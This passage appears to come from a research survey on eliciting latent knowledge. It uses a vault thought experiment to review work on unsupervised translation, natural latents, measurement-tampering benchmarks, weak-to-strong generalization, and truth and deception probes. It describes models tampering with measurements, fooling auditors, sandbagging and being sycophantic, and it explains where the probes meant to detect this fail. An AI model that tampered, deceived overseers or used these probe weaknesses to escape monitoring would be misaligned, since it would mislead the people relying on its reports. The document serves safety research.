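Shrestha and Fu restore uniqueness by matching several distributions at once. A rearrangement that preserves a bell curve with mean 50 doesn't preserve one with mean 60. They divide both sets of data by some shared trait $u$, such as hair color in photographs and cartoons of faces, and require one translator to match every group. Their condition is that for any two separate regions of the data, at least one group must give the regions different probabilities. If each pair of groups fails this condition with probability at most $\rho$, then $I$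 groups identify the translator with probability at least

$$1 - \rho^{\,I(I-1)/2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, two groups give only 50%, but four give 98.4%. If the condition fails only in small regions, the translator's errors are small too.

On handwritten digits, the average visual distance between a translated image and the correct one was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the best of the other methods. However, the trait in that experiment was the digit itself, so the groups already matched sevens with sevens, which was most of what the other methods got wrong. For the owner, the equivalent would be knowing which latent states involve a missing diamond. She could use the hour or the guards on duty as the trait instead. Unlike the earlier results on independent factors, this one doesn't require tampering and theft to be independent within each hour, but she would still need the correct frequency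 of hidden thefts at each hour to match against.

Other conditions need less information about groups. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) chooses the map that moves the data least, and proves that this map is unique for many ways of measuring movement. For example, a program can turn a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 into one with mean 10 and the same variance by adding 10 to each number or by subtracting each number from 10. The average squared movement is 100 for adding and 104 for subtracting, so the rule picks adding. The rule picks the right map only if the right map moves the data least. It's also hard to see how to measure the distance between a latent state and an English sentence.

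In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) show that one correct pair is enough if each source feature affects few target features, in a pattern that lets a learner tell the source features apart. Under this assumption, searching for the sparsest map leaves only maps that reorder the features or transform each one separately. Matching distributions reduces these to a finite number, and a single randomly drawn pair rules out all but the correct map with probability one. In practice, they suggest using up to ten pairs for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

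The proof uses a random pair to rule out the remaining rivals, which works because each of them agrees with the correct map almost nowhere. The owner has many correct pairs, but they all come from cases she can label, where the human simulator agrees with the direct translator, so they can't rule out the simulator. The theorem excludes the simulator in a different way, by assuming that the right map is reversible. The simulator isn't reversible, because it gives the same answer for a real diamond and a good fake. But the direct translator isn't reversible either if it leaves out details that people have no concepts for.

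### When the two sides describe different things

Matching distributions can also cause translation errors. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, by Zhao, Hu and Risteski, studies systems that map sentences from all languages into a shared representation and then decode them into any language. A common aim is to make the representations of different languages statistically indistinguishable. Zhao, Hu and Risteski prove that, without further assumptions about the training texts, a system that achieves this must have a large error on at least one translation task.

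Suppose 80% of the French sentences are about the weather but only 20% of the German ones are. If the two languages' representations have the same distribution, a decoder into English produces the same share of weather sentences from both. If that share is 50%, at least 30% of the translations from each language are wrong. Any other share lowers this minimum for one language and raises it for the other.

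The owner would have this problem if she matched the predictor's states to ordinary human accounts of vaults. If thefts occur in 1% of those accounts but in 30% of the plans an AI system proposes, a reporter that matches the accounts must be wrong about at least 29% of the plans. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that correct translations be plausible, not that they match the frequencies of human text, since whales presumably don't talk about the same things as people. Zhao and colleagues show that if all the languages arise from shared meanings through suitable encoders and decoders, the number of language pairs needed for training grows only in proportion to the number of languages. Their result still relies on paired sentences, though not for every pair of languages.

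### Do separately trained models share a structure?

Whether unpaired matching works on real data depends on how similar the two structures are. Researchers found early on that a simple transformation, such as a rotation, could line up the word embeddings of two languages, and unsupervised translation has since worked between English and French. But the word-matching methods typically relied on vocabulary the languages shared, and distant languages share much less.

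Huh and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images. One way to measure convergence is to list the inputs most similar to each input according to each model, then count how many appear on both models' lists. This measure is called neighbor overlap. Other measures compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

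*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained from randomly mismatched inputs. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures then disappeared. Neighbor overlap remained, although the distances to those neighbors differed between models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the highest score over many layers, and regards global convergence as an open question.

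Researchers also disagree about what the models converge on. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones. Among trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining convergence to shared architecture and data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbor overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence doesn't justify inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

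Even perfect neighbor overlap between models would be a weak guide to the tampered cases. A person who sees only the footage would find a hidden theft most similar to cases in which the diamond is safe, while a predictor that has detected the theft may treat it as most similar to other thefts. A map that preserved the person's neighbors would therefore wrongly group the theft with the safe cases.

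### Translating embeddings without pairs

All of these measures need paired examples because they compare two models' representations of the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without pairs. For training, each model embedded a different set of a million passages, drawn from user questions and Wikipedia answers.

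Vec2vec sends both kinds of embedding through a shared representation. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec is trained to make its translations indistinguishable. It must also recover each embedding after translating it and translating it back, and preserve the similarities between pairs of embeddings. Preserving these similarities rules out many of Shrestha and Fu's rearrangements. If distances must stay the same, a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, whereas an equilateral triangle fits in six. Similarly, if the cloud of embeddings is irregular enough, there may be only one good fit.

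Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For some pairs of models, this test showed little because the original embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched 82% to 100% of the time. Training was unstable, so these figures come from the best of several attempts. An owner without paired examples would need another way to identify a good attempt.

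The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar text. For one combination of models, accuracy fell from 84% on the original kind of text to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. The translated medical records were still about as close to the correct embeddings as the original kind of text had been, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Most medical records presumably resemble each other, so a translation can be close to the right one but even closer to hundreds of wrong ones. Similarly, a map between world models could have a good average score and still translate a state where the diamond has been secretly stolen into one where it is safe.

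### Latent variables that any good model must contain

These experiments measure how often concepts match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a match is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of any latent variable Bob might use, provided that Bob's fully explains how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related.

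Her latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$.

For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural for two well-separated portions of the gas. This is because we can estimate the temperature very precisely from either portion, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion provide practically no information about those in the other.

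If Alice's latent variable is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. Each observable contains all the information in her variable, so the two observables share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the information too. The converse also holds. Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since conditioning on either makes the two independent. To guarantee that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable has to determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, this kind of naturalness can be calculated from a probability distribution.

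Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out the cost of approximation. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other batch's majority is 0.058 bits. In general, if Bob's variable misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's misses redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty that remains about hers once we know his is at most

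$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For the coin, the bias makes the batches exactly independent, so it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This tolerance is a problem for the vault. Suppose the diamond is there in 90% of cases, visibly gone in 9.99%, and gone behind a fake picture in 0.01%. Let the observables be two frames of footage that always agree, each recording only whether a diamond appears. Either frame leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.0015 bits about whether the diamond is really there, so the diamond's presence is very nearly redundant. But "the camera shows a diamond" meets both conditions exactly. Knowing it leaves the same 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the real diamond, which is well within the bound of 0.003 and comes entirely from possible hidden thefts.

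The owner could choose observables beyond the footage, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light reflected from it. The diamond's presence might then be a natural latent even during a hidden theft. But the theorem applies only if both agents make the same predictions about the observables, and during a hidden theft the owner and the predictor expect different weights. The result gives her some reason to believe that a translation exists for ordinary concepts, which Christiano and colleagues assumed, but it doesn't identify the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

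### From other models to people

Most of the evidence for shared structure comes from comparing models with each other. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. Their text models all learned from human writing, so the models may agree because they learned how people describe things. That would explain the agreement even if the models don't share concepts for things people don't notice.

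Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have a short list of things a word might mean, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognize. This makes it more likely that a predictor has a variable for diamonds. It probably also has one for what people believe about diamonds, and a person would recognize either.

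In practice, vec2vec also has embeddings from both models, but nobody can record the owner's world model as embeddings. A developer has to rely on what people say, or on a prior trained on it, and this favors the human simulator. If the prior assigns 99% to a safe diamond and 0.01% to a hidden theft, as the human net did earlier, the simulator's account of a hidden theft is 9,900 times as plausible as the direct translator's. The two give the same account in ordinary cases, so every hidden theft in the data moves the learner further toward the simulator.

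In the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, wrong translators eventually produce implausible translations. One that mistakes "reef" for "ocean basin" will at some point report sea turtles in the deep ocean, where they don't live. This exposes mistakes that are unrelated to what people find plausible. The simulator bases its answers on a prediction of what a person would believe, so it won't report anything like the turtles. A prior that covered many cases together might catch the simulator through suspicious correlations, but the simulator could adjust for those as it could for other consistency checks. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves mention that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

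Their requirement that no two source texts share a translation would exclude the simulator, but it would also exclude a direct translator that leaves out bacteria. Their extension to translators that lose information would allow the simulator again. The owner could instead change the prior, for example by telling a language model that some of these plans involve hidden thefts. If the new prior made a hidden theft as plausible as a safe diamond, it would no longer favor the simulator on those cases, but it wouldn't favor the direct translator either. To make it favor the direct translator, she would have to say which plans are likely to involve hidden thefts, which she can't judge.

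Matching one model to another could still be useful to a developer who already had a faithful reporter for a weak predictor. She could translate a stronger predictor's states into the weaker one's representation and use the old reporter. The translation might be unreliable on unfamiliar cases, since vec2vec did badly on some medical records. And if the stronger predictor modeled a way to fool the camera that the weaker one did not, the weaker one's representation might be unable to encode it.

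## What trained reporters do on cases the labels leave open

When several translators fit the labels, training returns one of them. Researchers can find out which by withholding some correct answers during training and scoring the translator against them afterward. They can do this when they invent the vault themselves, because they then know about thefts that would be hidden from a real vault's owner.

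Most of these experiments report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A score near 0 means the classifier separates the two kinds of case well but ranks them in the wrong order.

### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the SmartVault from short computer programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber make changes. Three measurements then check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has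 rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. All three measurements therefore pass even though the diamond is gone.

The predictor, a 350-million-parameter language model for code, learned to predict individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97. Its training data included 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, the diamond was gone but every measurement passed. The task was to distinguish these fakes from real diamonds without correct labels for the untrusted programs. A reporter that only predicts whether all the measurements will pass fits every trusted label, but its prediction does not directly distinguish fakes from real diamonds.

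One baseline trained the model on the trusted labels alone. Another trained it to predict all the measurements, in the hope that it would be more confident about real diamonds. Roger and colleagues also tried several methods that used probes. They trained one probe to recognize cases where the measurements contradicted each other, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, then used it to look for successful attempts. They trained another to tell trusted from untrusted positive cases, on the theory that fakes would look the strangest. For a third, they removed from the activations whatever linearly predicted that all the measurements would pass, and trained the probe on what was left.

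They repeated the comparison on three other tasks:

| Task | Parameters | What a fake is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | 350 million | The diamond is gone but all checks pass | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 1.4 billion | The AI fools the auditor | The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Conditions that trigger edits to a text | 7 billion | Other conditions cause similar edits | Two probes beat the baselines |
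| Correctness of computer functions | 2 billion | A wrong function passes its tests | No method improved much on the baselines |

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a model on the hidden correct labels. It was almost perfect on the stories, so the stories contained the information needed to detect the fakes. Yet probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above real successes. This may be because some AIs in the untrusted stories made real profits by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering. On the Python vault, Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the model trained on correct labels.

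The probe for failed tampering depends on failed attempts resembling successful ones. The tasks about text and functions contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering, which Roger and colleagues consider a major way those tasks were unrealistic. The vault's owner would have the same problem if a sophisticated attack looked nothing like a clumsy one.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

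In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made the model's own answers unreliable, whereas in the Python vault the measurements are unreliable. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a wrong rule when it contains the name Bob. For addition problems, for example, the wrong rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

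The most demanding test trained a linear probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe can fit the labels on Alice's questions by tracking either the right answer or the answer the model has learned to give, because the two are the same there but differ on Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovered:

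$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.53 on average, which is the floor, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method, which compared the activations for the two possible answers, scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap when the probe had to carry over both from Alice to Bob and from easy questions to hard ones. It recovered 89% when the probe only had to carry over from Alice to Bob. Results on the harder test varied by task, with 92% of the gap recovered on the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions.

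Whether a probe tracked the truth depended on its layer. In the middle layers, probes usually gave the right answer even when the model went on to give Bob's answer. In later layers, they sometimes copied the model's output instead. Training the same kind of probe on the same labels could therefore produce either result.

Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose score on the training distribution was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90 and chance was 0.50, they would choose the earliest layer that scored at least 0.88. A developer could apply this rule using only the labels she has. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked better, so its success here is weaker evidence that it would work on a different kind of predictor.

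CCS, the consistency method, rarely copied the model's output, but it recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. It recovered just 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's, so adding data from the cases of interest didn't help.

Mallen and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases far from its center. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Bob's name in the prompt could have made his cases look unusual, but the method did worse on questions where the models had barely learned his mistakes, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

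Unlike the labeler in the vault, Alice is never wrong, so a probe that tracked what Alice would say would have scored perfectly. These experiments therefore show that a probe can disagree with the model's output, but they don't test whether it would disagree with a labeler who had been fooled.

In later work, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompts (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They recovered the word by reading the model's activations, but they could also recover it just by prompting the model, so the secret was not especially well hidden.

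### Strong students with weak teachers

The experiments so far used correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labels with mistakes, which a reporter that simulates its labeler fits better than a truthful one does. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The ceiling was the same larger model trained on correct labels instead. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the small model and the ceiling.

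The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. In chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

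The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels exactly would recover none of the gap.

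Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of small models are hard for large pretrained models to fit. They also added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or even hurt performance, when the student was only slightly larger than the teacher.

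### When copying is easy

The vault's predictor may be very good at predicting people, so Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a student can easily predict its teacher. In one experiment, the teacher was a linear probe that read some of a model's features, and the student was a probe that read all of them. So the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes, and improved very little on its teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

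They then made it trivial for the student to copy the teacher by adding the teacher's opinion to every prompt ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect"). The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, though that figure varied widely between tasks. This experiment is probably their closest to the human simulator, because a predictor that models its labelers in detail holds their opinion in its latent state, where a reporter can read it almost as easily as the student read the prompt.

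Another experiment used only correct labels for easy cases, as the vault's owner would, and trained models on 50,000 easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest, they did about as well as they had without the training, or slightly worse, so the training did not draw out whatever ability they had on those puzzles.

Burns and colleagues also worried that their models' pretraining data had included human-level answers to many of the tasks, which could make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. So they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label photographs for a vision model that had been pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the vision model trained on its labels was right 64.2% of the time. The same vision model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on AlexNet's labels closed 41.5% of the gap between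 AlexNet and that result, so the effect doesn't require pretraining data that contains the answers.

### Why students improve on their teachers

Since 2023, much of the work on this effect has tried to explain it. One line of theory limits the student's error by how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality as

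$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon),$$

where the misfit measures the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.07. A perfect simulator of the teacher has no misfit, so the inequality promises no improvement. Disagreement is also not enough without a small $\epsilon$, because a student can disagree with its teacher and be wrong.

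The same paper identifies an ideal case in which $\epsilon$ disappears. This case requires the student's predictions to match the average prediction of the teachers that could have gone with that student. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary from one teacher to another, but not mistakes that all of them make. It would therefore not cancel the mistake in the vault example, since every person who sees a good enough fake picture will make it.

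Other explanations rely on something that keeps the student from learning the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater student capacity, stronger regularization, and early stopping as examples. It then studies a simple linear case with none of these, in which the number of new examples the teacher labels is the central factor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theory in which the student improves because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and adds that the teacher must start out fairly accurate and well calibrated.

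A teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that only the part of a teacher's error that passes through to the student matters, so the best teacher for one student may not be the best for another. A developer choosing among labelers would therefore need to know how many mistakes each one makes and which of them her reporter could learn.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with a systematic bias, such as a misleading feature that usually matches the right answer. It proposes retraining the student on the cases where the student is most confident. This could help with some biases, but in the vault example the human simulator is 99.99% confident that the stolen diamond is safe, so retraining on confident cases would reinforce its mistake.

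### Do truth probes work on new subjects?

Researchers also study the default result of training by fitting a probe to true and false statements about one subject and testing it on another. Published results disagree about how well such probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found widespread transfer failures in three models of up to eight billion parameters. Probes from different tasks transferred better when they pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. When a penalty limited each probe to a few features, probes for different tasks shared almost none.

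*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported a more favorable result. Probes trained on simple factual statements were better at ranking answers to a multi-subject exam than probes trained on the exam itself. Both papers tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the model alone can't explain the difference in results.

What a trained reporter does on cases the labels leave open may depend partly on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not". From the fourth layer on, they were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe might do this if it detected whether the things a statement mentions belong together and ignored the "not". In the middle layers,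 probes trained on the same statements also worked on negated ones. Training scores were excellent in both sets of layers, so they could not be used to predict which probes would fail.

This failure resembles the translator "exactly one of $d$ and $t$" in the four-state vault. Ordinary training on ordinary labels can evidently produce something like it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared many kinds of truth and lying. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for five general kinds of truth transferred well to each other. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five, and a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on them. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a direction that worked everywhere existed, but training on labels from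 a single kind had produced a different one.

The same paper found that sycophancy was closer to the other kinds in base models than in models further trained as chat assistants. A reporter's behavior on unlabeled cases can therefore depend on how developers trained the predictor after pretraining, even if the labels stay the same.

### Do deception probes work in new situations?

Deception is closer to the vault owner's concern, since a model that deceives gives an answer that conflicts with information it has. Researchers usually get labels by instructing a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes this way in 2025 and tested them where models deceived without being told to, for example to cover up insider trading.

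*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) measured how much such a probe loses in a new situation. It compared the transferred probe with one trained on the new situation's own labels, using only 100 main directions of variation in the activations:

| Test situation | Transferred probe | Probe trained on that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
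| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained enough information to detect deception in all three situations. The transferred probe did worse because training on its labels had produced a direction that didn't carry over. A developer without labels for sandbagging couldn't see this from her training results.

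Researchers can sometimes identify what the probes learn instead. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on neutrally worded examples relied on features of style, and small changes in wording made them fail. Adding four styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on new styles. But these probes still detected whether the model had instructions to deceive, not whether it had given a deceptive answer. The labels fitted both descriptions, and adding more styles couldn't show which one a probe had learned. That requires cases in which a model has instructions to deceive but happens to answer correctly.

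Using a separate probe for each kind of deception has had limited success. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds, such as forgery and evasion. Only eight of the 16 probes were among the three best at detecting the kind they were trained for. For several kinds, many of the other probes also did well, which suggests they had all learned some general sign of an intention to deceive.

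### Training several solutions on purpose

If several solutions fit the labels, a developer can try to find more than one before choosing. Training the same network several times may not be enough, because every run can rely on the same easy feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead trained one network with several outputs, called heads, and rewarded the heads for differing on unlabeled examples.

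Suppose every labeled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One head could learn to recognize the animal and another the background. Both fit the labels but classify a cow on sand differently, so labeling one such photograph is enough to choose between them.

The loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

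The first term penalizes errors on the labeled cases. The term $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabeled cases, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues used mutual information rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree completely while using the same feature. The last term keeps each head's share of yes answers near an expected value, so that a head can't give one answer to everything.

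In the four-state vault, suppose that each state makes up a quarter of the unlabeled data and that the owner expects half the answers to be yes. The only pair of different translators that makes all three terms zero is the direct translator $d$ and "exactly one of $d$ and $t$". Their answers are statistically independent. The human simulator answers yes in three states out of four, so the last term penalizes it. The method therefore finds both the right translator and one that is wrong in every tampered case, and the loss doesn't indicate which is right.

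Lee and colleagues used extra information to choose a head, usually labels on the examples where the heads disagreed most. In their test on bird photographs, every waterbird in the labeled data was over water and every landbird was over land. With two heads and 16 extra labels, the method was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of independently trained models reached 34.8%, or 36.0% when the extra labels were used to choose between them, so most of the improvement came from training for diversity. On photographs of faces, where the misleading pattern was weaker, the method reached only 55% on the hardest group.

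They could also choose a head without new labels. In another task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and in the labeled data the digit always matched the vehicle. When the two no longer matched, other methods did no better than chance, while this method was right more than 75% of the time. A map of the pixels each head relied on showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A person who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right head from a single labeled image.

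Neither kind of choice is easy for the vault's owner. Her reporters disagree most on tampered cases, which she can't label. To choose by looking at which of the predictor's variables each reporter uses, she would need to know which variable represents the diamond and which represents the screen, which is the problem she started with.

The results of such methods depend heavily on the unlabeled data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the labeled data and disagree elsewhere. If the first model is the human simulator, it answers yes in both tampered states of the vault. A second model that disagrees with it there answers no in both, which makes it the translator "$d$ and not $t$". The direct translator is neither model, because in the tampered states it answers yes only when the diamond is there.

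*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves a similar result for a simple two-dimensional problem. A version of Lee and colleagues' method that trains its models one after another finds the true function only when the misleading feature is right for exactly half of the unlabeled data. The vault's owner doesn't know how often tampering hides a theft, so she can't arrange this balance. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* shows that minimizing some common losses for rewarding disagreement doesn't always maximize disagreement.

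Diverse reporters could still help an owner who only wants to know when not to trust an answer. A cautious reporter relies on other reporters that disagree, and these methods search for them. But if training rewards disagreement, at least one reporter may flag nearly every unlabeled plan, including many harmless ones.

### What a good result is evidence for

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answers, which can influence how a method is developed. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later testing. Roger and colleagues used correct labels to decide which techniques to present in their main results. A developer working on questions nobody can answer can't select methods this way and should expect somewhat worse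 results.

The questions also use concepts that people and models largely share. The models learned from human writing, and the questions are about arithmetic, film reviews, or whether an object is in a list. None of these experiments includes a question about an attack that people couldn't understand even after an explanation. The vision experiment comes closer to a model without human labels, but the photographs still show ordinary objects.

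A planted error may also be easier to separate from the truth than one a model acquires naturally. Mallen and colleagues' models already represented many of the right answers before fine-tuning, and their main fine-tuning method changed the weights only slightly to add Bob's mistakes. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76% on the same models. Their prompts marked every wrong answer with Bob's name. A naturally acquired mistake might have no such marker, and it might also affect the middle layers.

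Even so, training can favor the truth by default when the labels also fit the labeler's view or the model's output, at least if the truth is prominent in the activations and the alternative is harder to represent. In the middle layers of the quirky models, probes usually found the truth without a penalty designed to favor it. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though copying them would have fit the labels better.

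The failures suggest that this bias is fragile. Adding a teacher's opinion to the prompt, moving a probe to a different layer, or asking about a different kind of lie could change which solution training found. A developer would learn more from a test in which the predictor represents its labelers' mistaken beliefs as clearly as the facts. If a method failed such a test with familiar concepts and known answers, she would have little reason to trust it on hidden thefts.
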